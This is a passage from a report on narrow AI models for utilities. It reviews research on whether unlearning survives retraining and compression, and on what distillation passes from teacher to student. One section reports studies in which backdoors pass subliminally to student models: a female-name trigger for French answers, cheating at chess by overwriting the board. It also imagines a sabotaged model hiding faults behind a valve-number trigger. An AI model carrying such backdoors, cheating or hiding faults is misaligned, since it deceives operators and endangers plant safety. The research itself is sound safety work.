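| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| The same, aimed at minor components | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Fine-tuning restored 90 per cent of the score lost to RMU, but only 18 per cent of the score lost to the last method, and only 9 per cent on the biology questions. This is the best evidence here that unlearning can last in an existing model, because general knowledge barely declined and the test used facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

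The method still falls some way short of removing abilities. The formula implies that enough retraining would eventually restore the minor components too, although Xiao and colleagues argue that the corrections from different examples would largely cancel out in those components. Adding the new step to RMU without CIR hardly helped, and the score after relearning was 53.9 per cent. The researchers also left compression for later work.

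### Routine retraining

Apart from the formula, everything so far concerns someone who trains the model on the unwanted subject. A utility would have no reason to do that, but it might fine-tune its model every spring on the past year's work orders. Can harmless data like this also bring back unlearned abilities?

Fine-tuning on harmless text can restore unlearned abilities. When McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on Wikitext, a collection of encyclopaedia articles, the versions made with RMU and ELM returned to their original biology scores. The Gauss-Newton version resisted this better, but it did not withstand fine-tuning on papers about related but harmless biology.

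Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested which harmless data does the most to undo unlearning. They took a language model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of those authors. Then they fine-tuned it on one of two sets of data. The first contained other facts about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, worded like the questions the model had unlearned.

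The second set brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested. In one case, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, long training on the first set recovered nothing, while a few updates on the second recovered names. Sentence form seemed to matter more than subject. In another test, on Harry Potter trivia, training on meaningless filler text recovered about as much as training on passages about Harry Potter.

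The researchers measured likeness of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer sentence)

Plant records are repetitive. Changing "Pump 3 tripped at 14:05" to "Pump 7 tripped at 09:40" takes five edits in 23 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.78. The two sets in the experiment had average similarities to the forgotten questions of only 0.23 and 0.45. If a utility turns its records into questions and answers that happen to resemble the format of the unlearned material, annual retraining on them could plausibly revive that material. Neither group trained on plant records, and nobody knows how often this would happen. A developer can reduce the risk by rewording the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning it. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, this also made the forgetting faster.

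If retraining restored the model's ability to write exploits, nobody would notice, because staff would check only whether it had learned the new valve names. The supplier's exam results would then be out of date, since the exam tested the model before it was retrained. A utility that relies on those results for safety has to repeat the exam after every round of training.

### Compression for small devices

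A model for a cabinet beside the pumps may have to fit into little memory. Engineers often shrink it by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels. A common rule is:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ), where Δ = largest weight ÷ (2^(N−1) − 1)

Suppose a model is compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the largest weight in a group is 0.7. The levels to which weights are rounded then lie 0.1 apart. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.28, both values round to 0.3, and the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. With 8 bits, the levels lie about 0.0055 apart, so the two values stay different after rounding. *QUAIL* (2026) states more generally that rounding is likely to cancel the unlearning if most weights moved by less than half the distance between levels.

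Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, measured the effect of rounding on models that had unlearned BBC news articles. At full precision, the unlearned models kept on average about 13 per cent of the original model's knowledge of the articles. After rounding to 4 bits, with no further training or special prompting, they had about 54 per cent.

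The researchers say this happens because the unlearned model forgets only within a narrow range of weights, and a small change in almost any direction moves it out of that range. They therefore simulated the rounding during unlearning and changed only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. With one version of gradient ascent, this reduced the 4-bit model's knowledge score from 50.1 to 28.3, about the level before compression. But its score on material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.

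*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) found a similar conflict. It applied unlearning through an adapter, a small set of added weights, and simulated rounding the adapter to 4 bits. Accuracy on the forgotten material rose from 3 to 26 per cent with gradient ascent and from 1 to 15 per cent with gradient difference. The paper's own method kept the material forgotten at 4 bits, but accuracy on retained material dropped to under 5 per cent, which makes the model useless.

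They also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but their figures do not support this well. Every model scored zero on the forgotten material at 8 bits, including some that had answered more than half of those questions correctly before rounding. The simulated rounding probably broke the models. The pattern changed again when Khan and Sohel merged the adapters into the main weights and compressed the result with standard software. The 4-bit models then showed no recovery, and two of the 8-bit models showed some.

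Other methods have done better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly held at both 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression to 4 bits raised the score for forgotten news knowledge by 9 points but lowered it for forgotten books by 5. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that compression alone recovered only a limited amount of private information, but recovered more when combined with other techniques.

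Whether compression undoes unlearning therefore depends on the method, the number of bits and even the order of operations. The supplier can check by running the exam on the exact compressed file that will go into the cabinet, rather than on the full-size model it came from. This takes little compute because it requires no training.

### If the operator controls the weights

A defender of unlearning can reply that in most of these tests the attacker has access that a utility would not allow. Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it for as long as they like and keep the result, and its publisher cannot stop them or repair the damage. But a utility keeps its model on its own computers, so an outsider would first have to break in. The utility can also repeat the unlearning after each update, as McKinney and colleagues suggest for companies that fine-tune models for customers.

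The reply is largely right about deliberate relearning. An intruder who can alter the weights could just as easily replace the whole model, so they would gain little by restoring a suppressed skill. A thief would also gain little, because models with such skills are free to download. For a utility, a model that relearns the skill after 100 steps of hostile training is therefore not much worse in this respect than one that takes 10,000.

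But controlling the weights does not stop an outsider who reaches the model through its inputs. Shankar and colleagues judge that suppressing knowledge is enough to stop casual questioners, but not a determined attacker who uses software to search for prompts that bring it out. Such an attacker only needs a way to get text into the model, and a maintenance note might provide one.

Controlling the weights also does not protect a utility from its own staff's routine work, because the people who control the weights are the ones who retrain and compress the model. Control helps only if they know that the ability can return, test for it after each change, and have kept the saved correction. Many utilities will not be in that position. For example, a vendor may compress a model before shipping it inside a pump controller and update it later, and the utility may never see the weights.

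The reply also weakens the wider argument. If a cut-down model is safe because the operator guards its weights, repeats its tests and restricts who can send it text, then much of the safety comes from those measures, which an operator could also apply to a general model. Suppression would still add a second barrier with little computation, since LOCUS took about half an hour on a single processor. But the utility could not count the hacking skill as absent when it decides what the model may connect to. For that, it would need a model whose developer kept the material out of the training data, or distilled the wanted abilities into fresh weights without transferring the skill.

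## When removal lasts, and what distillation passes on

A developer can produce weights that never held the unwanted ability, either by training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one (distillation) or by keeping the material out of the training data. In tests, both approaches last much longer than unlearning alone, so premise 3 holds for some narrow models made this way. However, distillation can also pass on traits the developer didn't intend, and the risk seems to depend mainly on the student's starting weights.

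### The same outputs from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves exactly as if it had never learned an ability has lost that ability. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone to serve as the standard of perfect removal.

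They then trained two students, on both languages, to match the output probabilities of the model that had never seen Korean. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The distillation loss fell almost to zero for both, so each student behaved like the model it was trained to match.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned both students on Korean text for 500 steps at several training speeds and took the fastest recovery as the result. The student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the model that had never seen Korean. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

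The two students gave almost identical answers before this fine-tuning, so an unlearning method could produce perfect behaviour and still leave most of the ability in the weights.

A developer who already had a never-exposed model would not need a student, so the researchers repeated the test with realistic teachers. They applied gradient difference, entropy maximisation or RMU to the original model, then distilled the result into a student with random initial weights. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the never-exposed model. This method requires the developer to label less than 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

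The result of distillation depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the weakest student learned from a teacher made with RMU. That teacher solved only 62 per cent of the wanted problems and still solved 6.8 per cent of the unwanted ones, while the teacher made with entropy maximisation solved 80 and 1.3 per cent respectively. *DUET* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a student copied all the behaviour of a model that gradient ascent had badly damaged. The student forgot too little of the unwanted material and lost much of its general knowledge.

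### Adding noise instead of starting afresh

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

Here θ_unlearned is the weights after unlearning, and N is random numbers like those used to start a new network. The fraction of the old weights to be removed is α, between 0 and 1, and β scales the noise. The student is an exact copy of the unlearned model when α is 0, and a fresh random network when α and β are both 1. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 that draws a random number of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212.

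The developer then repairs the damaged copy by distilling the unlearned model into it. In the experiments, distillation stopped once the copy had regained at least 95 per cent of the unlearned model's performance on the wanted tasks, or had gone through the training data once.

A higher α made relearning slower but required more repair. In the Korean experiment, an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while the arithmetic experiment needed 0.55 or more. The strength of the noise made less difference. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

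Those were small models built for the experiment, and half of the bilingual model's training text was in Korean. For a more realistic test, the researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, and tried to remove the biology and hacking knowledge covered by the WMDP questions. They shrank the weights (α = 0.25) but added no noise. The model relearned both subjects more slowly.

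However, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, was 4.88 per cent lower on average. Some other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well, so UNDO had no clear lead here. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, because their distillation text was only 0.015 per cent the size of Gemma's original training data. They expect that large developers, with more compute and the original data, would not have this problem, but a small supplier adapting somebody else's open model for waterworks would probably lack both.

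### Keeping the material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. Their filter first searched for listed words, such as "pathogen". The stricter version dropped every document with at least two of these words, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A looser version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which judged the words in context. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of performance in unrelated subjects.

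They then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific papers of the kind they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia articles, which is closer to a utility's annual update. This left the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text.

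The protection had several gaps:

- When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage. Circuit breaking helped to prevent this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.
- Attacks that altered the numbers inside the model raised its scores on multiple-choice questions. They failed when the model had to rate each answer separately, so they may have improved its guessing rather than its knowledge.
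- Filtering does not seem to remove tendencies such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise facts found in few documents, and that tendencies do not depend on such facts.

The first gap matters most to a utility. An assistant that searches the plant's engineering documents can find information that its developer filtered out of its training data. If those documents explain how to change the pump controller's settings remotely, the assistant can still pass that explanation on.

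O'Brien and colleagues also warn that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They think suitable training material would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions alone cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering whole documents is also imprecise, because dropping an article over one dangerous paragraph loses the harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

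The largest token-filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but no worse in subjects further from medicine. Restoring its medical performance to normal took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as restoring that of a model treated with the unlearning method RMU.

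The token-filtered models were also easier to control. When trained to refuse medical questions, they refused about twice as many as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. That would be useful in a plant, where a model that declines to answer is safer than one that makes something up.

### Isolating or suppressing knowledge during training

Filtering depends on correct labels, but a large collection of text will always include some mislabelled passages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which reserves some of a model's weights for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to that subject, only the reserved weights change, and the developer deletes them after training. The developer decides beforehand where the skill should go, so they don't have to find it in a finished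 model.

The researchers used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of other knowledge, it removed more biology than filtering out only biology articles, or filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well. It was also less affected by labelling errors.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during the original training. They removed the most medical fifth of the text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical 5 per cent. Gradient ascent gives poor results on a finished model, but here the ordinary steps in between could repair the damage to other subjects.

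They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens of text this took. The RMU models had also been trained on filtered data.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
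| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone, and DETER added almost no error on general text. But 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning is only 0.01 per cent of the model's training data, and every method in the table eventually failed. On medical exam questions, DETER's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the attack.

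The filtered models here withstood only about 0.1 million tokens of retraining, whereas those of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 300 million. The difference probably comes mostly from what the researchers measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their vocabulary and style, but answering WMDP questions requires particular facts. The models also differed in size and training data. A supplier's claim that a model resists a certain amount of retraining therefore means little unless the supplier also says which ability it tested.

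### How a student learns from unrelated data

The work on UNDO suggests that a student does not learn whatever its teacher no longer shows. Research on subliminal learning seems to conflict with this. In subliminal learning, a student picks up one of its teacher's traits from training data with no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also developed a preference for owls.

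Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about it, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher slightly. If the student takes one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights move towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about.

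A short calculation shows why. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J hold the rates at which the outputs change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference, with a step size of η, the student's weights change by Δ = η JᵀJd. Multiplying this by d gives:

d · Δ = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative, and the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's change. The inputs affect J and therefore the size of the effect, but not its sign, so deleting every mention of owls from the data cannot reverse the effect.

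The theorem covers only a single training step, and real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the effect over a complete training run. They used small networks with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It never trained on a digit, yet it read an average of 55 per cent of the test digits correctly over 100 runs.

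The researchers then repeated the training but removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit reading. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The unwanted part of each step was tiny, but it added up because it pointed the same way on most steps.

### Abilities and backdoors

Early studies of subliminal learning mostly concerned simple traits, such as a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues reported in *Beyond Owls* (October 2026) that more complex traits can also pass from a teacher model to a student. In each experiment, they gave a teacher a new ability or habit and had it write text on another subject. They filtered the text, then used it to train a student that started from the same base model.

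| Trait | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network (share of variation explained) | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers to general requests | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to general requests | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
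| Answering in French when a prompt contains a female name | About 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with a male name or no name |
| Cheating at chess | 100,000 number sequences | Nearly every game | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The first row is the clearest case of a new ability. The researchers invented the network for the experiment, so the student's base model could not have already learned it. Before training, only 3 of the model's 3,000 answers even had the right format.

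The French habit is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The student learned both the behaviour and its trigger, although its training data contained neither names nor French. It also answered in French for 20.2 per cent of prompts with female names that the teacher had not trained on. Rates ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent across three separate runs.

In the chess experiment, the model played an engine it could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. The researchers made the teacher cheat by adding a fixed set of numbers to one of its internal layers. To check whether training on number sequences could itself cause cheating, they trained other students on sequences from an unaltered teacher and from teachers with random alterations. Those students cheated in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

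A backdoor of this kind would be hard to find in a plant. Suppose a supplier's large model had learned, by accident or sabotage, to report "no action needed" whenever a certain valve number appeared. A smaller model distilled from it could sometimes do the same, and an engineer who read all of its training data would find nothing wrong.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer can happen, but do not estimate how often it happens in practice. In three of the four main experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest next tokens instead of only the text. With text alone, the random-network ability did not transfer at all, and the backdoor reached at most 17 per cent with 4.5 million sequences. These text-only results are only partly reassuring, because developers often use a teacher's probabilities in ordinary distillation.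 In several experiments, though, the researchers changed only one type of layer, which strengthened the effect and is not standard practice.

One of several proposed defences penalises the student for moving away from its base model early in training (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*). When students learned from a teacher's solutions to maths problems, the penalty cut the average rise in the unwanted animal preference from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points and kept most of the improvement in maths. But when Kitkana and Arora tried a version of the method on their digit networks, the students still recognised 49 per cent of the digits.

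Most defences also require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues try to find an unknown one. They fine-tune the same base model on several sets of data from one teacher and compare the changes in its weights. A trait should leave nearly the same mark every time, while the skills needed for each set vary. They therefore look for the direction:

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S measures how much the changes vary between sets. In a simplified case, a direction with an average change of 2 and a variance of 4 scores 0.5, and one with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 scores 50. The developer can exaggerate the highest-scoring direction to see how it affects the model's behaviour, then remove it. The method always returns some direction, so a person has to judge whether that direction represents a harmful trait. The researchers demonstrated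 the method on animal preferences, which are much simpler than a backdoor.

### The role of the starting weights

The two sets of findings are consistent if a student model's starting weights determine what it picks up from its teacher. The students that resisted relearning in Lee and colleagues' experiments started from random weights, while the students that learned subliminally in the other work started from the same weights as their teachers.

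Tests with unrelated models support this. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from a different developer, on the letter-counting teacher's answers. It scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for a control. Direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent, so it could learn the task.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma in every combination of teacher and student. When both came from the same model, students preferred owls in 7 to 29 per cent of answers. No mixed pair exceeded about 2 per cent. The same-model rates for malicious answers were 45 per cent for Qwen, 8 per cent for Gemma and under 1 per cent for Llama. Every mixed pair was also under 1 per cent.

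This evidence is good but incomplete. Qwen and Llama differ in design, training data and weights, so a mixed pair changes several things at once. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the two students differed only in their starting weights, but the experiment tested whether a student keeps an old ability, not whether it acquires a new one. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which unsafe behaviour passed between different model families through filtered records of AI agents' actions.

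Starting a student network from fresh weights does not by itself prevent distillation from passing on a capability. In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a small network learned to recognise 3s from its larger teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, even though the two networks did not share starting weights.

An unwanted ability can therefore reach a student in two ways. The teacher's outputs may contain information about it, which any student can learn, or the student may share the teacher's starting weights. Unlearning the ability in the teacher first largely prevents the first, and starting the student from random weights prevents the second. Lee and colleagues did both, which probably explains why their students were so resistant. A developer who distils an ordinary general model into random weights and leaves hacking out of the examples has prevented only the second.

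What a student model learns from its teacher also depends on the training method. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) examines a form of distillation in which the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. The teachers and the student started from the same weights. The student could learn a new way of combining facts but not new facts. Breaking into a pump controller takes both skill and facts, so blocking only the facts would give only partial protection.

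### The difficulty with pruning

Pruning takes little compute because it keeps the original weights, but for the same reason it is a weak way to remove abilities. Like the student that started from the bilingual weights, a pruned model may show no sign of a removed ability and still relearn it quickly.

Retraining can make this worse. Developers often prune a general model and then distil the original into what is left, as Nemotron-H's developers did. The teacher still has the unwanted ability and the student still has many of the teacher's weights, so the ability can pass to the student in both ways. Kitkana and Arora note that developers commonly start a student from its teacher's weights because this often improves the result.

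How much of an unwanted ability survives this process is uncertain. The theorem about subliminal learning assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, which is no longer quite true if the student has been heavily pruned. In one of the small parity networks of Michaud and colleagues, an extra training step before pruning made the unwanted task unrecoverable. None of the subliminal learning experiments described here used a pruned student.

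A cautious developer could unlearn the general model first, prune it, damage the remaining weights as in UNDO, and then repair them by distilling from the unlearned model. This would lose part of the saving from pruning, and the developer would need to test whether the removal lasts. A utility is unlikely to do any of this itself, but it can ask the supplier which weights the model started from and which model it was distilled from. If the model is a pruned copy of a general one, failing a hacking test is weak evidence that it has lost the skill.

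The difficulty does not arise for a sensor-only model that starts from random weights and learns only from domain data.

### What an industrial model would need

Researchers have tested these methods on Korean, arithmetic, biology, medicine and multiple-choice questions about hacking, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. None of the experiments removed an ability from a model for industrial control, and there is a reason to expect that to be harder.

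English and Korean are easy to separate, but the knowledge needed to maintain a pump controller overlaps with the knowledge needed to attack it. In the medical experiments, performance in biology fell more than in other subjects because biology is the closest to medicine. At a waterworks, the skills closest to the unwanted ability are the ones the job requires, so a filter strict enough to remove everything useful to an intruder might leave a model that cannot understand a technician's note about a failed controller.

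A supplier would therefore need to run a relearning test on facts about control equipment and compare the result with that of a model of the same size that had not been exposed to those facts before the test. It would also need to test the model with access to the plant's own manuals, since a model can use what it reads there.

The abilities we want to keep also need separate tests. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that a student model can match its teacher's main score and still lack other abilities that matter in use. A distilled bearing model might match its teacher on a thousand ordinary readings but lose the teacher's ability to recognise a fault that occurs once in ten years.

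## How reliable narrow models are in rare conditions

A distilled bearing model can pass a year of ordinary tests and still miss a fault that occurs once in ten years. Premise 4 requires the narrow model to be at least as reliable at the job as a general one, including in rare conditions. Experiments on reactor control, forecasting and grid calculations only partly support this premise. Broad training helps when it includes the kind of change the model later encounters. Otherwise, broad and specialised models have failed in much the same way, often without warning.

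### Brittle or unpredictable

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. A model is brittle if its performance drops sharply after a modest shift. It is unpredictable if its performance varies within familiar conditions, so that it can handle one input well and a nearly identical one badly.

Suppose a utility trains a load forecaster on four mild winters in which the temperature never fell below −8 °C and each degree of cold added 100 megawatts of demand. Then a storm brings −20 °C. Below −10 °C, many heat pumps can't supply enough heat and switch to electric heating elements, so each further degree adds 200 megawatts. The forecaster has learned only the 100-megawatt rate, so it predicts 1,200 megawatts more demand than at −8 °C. The true increase is 2,200 megawatts, which leaves the utility 1,000 megawatts short.

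This forecaster is brittle but predictable, because it would make the same mistake every time. A general language model that gave three different forecasts for the same ordinary day would be unpredictable, like some of the agents in the smart-home study. Repeated tests on ordinary days reveal unpredictability, but testing for brittleness requires data from conditions that are new to the model, and there may be none for record cold.

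The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone controller, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, the human champions won easily. Models that read medical scans also perform worse when the scans come from another manufacturer's machine.

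### A small language model at the reactor controls

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a language model with 360 million parameters to change the power of a simulated nuclear reactor. (They are not the team that developed UNDO.) They started from SmolLM2, an existing small language model, so their model is topic-bound in this report's terms.

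The model receives the starting power and the target power, and writes six numbers. These are a position, a start time and a speed for each of two banks of control rods, which absorb neutrons and lower the power as they move in. A simulator called KOMODO carries out the command and calculates the final power. The score depends only on this result:

error = |final power − target power| ÷ target power

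If the target is 80 per cent of full power and the reactor ends at 78, the error is 2.5 per cent.

The model first learned to write valid rod commands without any power figures, then learned which command suits each change in power. A version that skipped the first stage came within 5 per cent of the target in only 0.3 per cent of runs. The researchers trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated scenarios and tested each on 2,000 new ones.

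| Training scenarios | Within 1% of target | Within 5% of target | Runs more than 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

The paper reports that variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, fell about 500-fold, from roughly 250 to 0.5. Variance is in squared units, so the typical spread fell about 22-fold. The paper's figures for the largest errors are inconsistent. It gives the best model's worst error as under 2 per cent, yet 53 of the 2,000 runs missed by more than 5 per cent, and the 99th percentile was 7.22 per cent. Errors of that size imply a variance of at least 0.75, so variance would have fallen at most about 330-fold. That is still a large improvement, but in a reactor the few worst errors matter more than the average.

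All the misses came in adjustments of less than 10 per cent, and almost all in the 75 runs where the model moved both banks at once. An operator who knew this could reject any command of that kind.

For comparison, the researchers tried two simple formulas that convert the requested change in power into a rod movement. A formula with one fixed multiplier came within 5 per cent in 40.7 per cent of runs. A formula with six multipliers, for different sizes and directions of change, did so in 75.8 per cent and failed mainly on large reductions. Neither formula could adjust the rods in response to the reactor, as an ordinary controller does, because the simulator accepts one command and returns one result. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these are weak baselines and have not yet reported a comparison with stronger conventional methods.

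They also tested the method under changed conditions, but each time they retrained the model on the new conditions first.

| Test | Training scenarios | Within 1% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rod positions, original model | 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| Original positions, model trained on two sets of positions | 50,000 for each set | 67.3% | 99.6% |
| Mirrored positions, same two-position model | 50,000 for each set | 58.4% | 90.3% |
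| Time allowed varies from 60 to 100 seconds | 10,000 | 22.4% | 83.4% |
| Second simulator, PyRK | 10,000 | Over 94% | Over 94% |

The model lost much of its precision at the original rod positions when it also covered a second set. This fits Leitão Filho and colleagues' conjecture that wider coverage on a fixed budget lowers reliability. But the model also had half as many examples of the original positions, and its success within 5 per cent rose slightly.

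Most of the drop from 92 per cent to the result with a varying time limit probably comes from having less data. The earlier model that also had 10,000 scenarios is a fairer comparison, and it scored 26.2 and 83.9 per cent.

PyRK treats the reactor as a single point instead of modelling it in space, and it needs two numbers instead of six. The high score on PyRK shows that the training method also works with a different simulator. The researchers trained a new model on PyRK's own scenarios, so they did not test whether the original model would work there too.

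The study shows that more data can make a small model much more predictable within known conditions. As the paper states, it does not measure brittleness. Every manoeuvre was a single step in simulation, with no sensor faults, damaged equipment or abnormal operation. The model's output also does not indicate how reliable a particular command is. The paper presents the model as a possible part of a larger system of checks, not as safe by itself.

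The study also does not compare narrow models with general ones, since it did not test a general model on the reactor task. The paper cites a score of 50 to 53 per cent for leading vision-language models on basic physics, but that score comes from tests in which the models estimated the size, speed and acceleration of objects in videos.

### Forecasts in unfamiliar weather

A load forecaster can fail in a cold spell because the weather forecast it receives is wrong, or because customers respond to the cold in a new way. Kaljevic and colleagues tested the first cause. In New England, as described earlier, the broadly pretrained Chronos-2 was more accurate than the locally trained TimesNet when the weather was correct, but less accurate when it was moderately wrong. The researchers also tested smaller and much larger weather errors in three regions. The table gives the average error of the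 day-ahead demand forecasts, with Chronos-2 first and TimesNet second.

| Weather information | New England (%) | California (%) | North American utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 3.23, 4.02 | 2.55, 3.08 | 2.69, 3.14 |
| Small random errors | 1.94, 1.98 | 2.32, 2.43 | 2.21, 2.32 |
| Very large random errors | 7.29, 5.17 | 3.75, 3.72 | 5.62, 5.33 |

With very bad weather forecasts, the local model did clearly better than the broadly trained model in New England and slightly better in the other two regions. But in all three regions, both models did better with no forecast than with a very bad one, and the broadly trained model did better than the local one when neither had a forecast. A utility that noticed a bad forecast and withheld it from its model would gain more than one that switched models.

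These random errors are less severe than real ones in one respect, because each hour's error is independent and they average out to zero, whereas a real forecast can be five degrees too warm for two days running. The scores are also averages over a year, which can hide a brief but serious failure. If a model's usual error is 2 per cent and it triples for two days, the annual average rises only to about 2.02 per cent.

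The locally trained models had some protection against unfamiliar levels of demand. Before each forecast, the software rescaled the past week's readings:

z = (y − μ) ÷ σ

Here y is a reading, μ is the week's average and σ is the week's spread. In a week that averages 15,000 megawatts with a spread of 1,500, a reading of 18,000 becomes 2. In a much colder week that averages 20,000 with a spread of 2,000, a reading of 24,000 also becomes 2. The model therefore receives a familiar pattern, and the software converts the model's answer back to megawatts. This helps when demand rises to a new level but keeps its daily shape, though it would not help if that shape changed, for example if heating elements moved the peak to four in the morning.

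### Grid models on altered networks

Power-flow software calculates the voltages and flows on a grid from its loads and generators, and related software chooses how much each generator should produce. Learned models do both faster than conventional solvers. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested how well three learned models work on unfamiliar grids: GENCO and GridSFM, which the case for broader models relied on, and a similar model, LUMINA. They compared each with the DC approximation, a quick, crude calculation that a useful model should beat.

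The researchers tested two versions of GENCO: the released model, trained on many grids, and the same model after fine-tuning on one 118-bus grid. When they altered that grid, the released version did worse than the DC approximation every time. The fine-tuned version always did better than the DC approximation, although its error grew by a factor of up to 5.5 when they removed lines and up to 20 when they added one.

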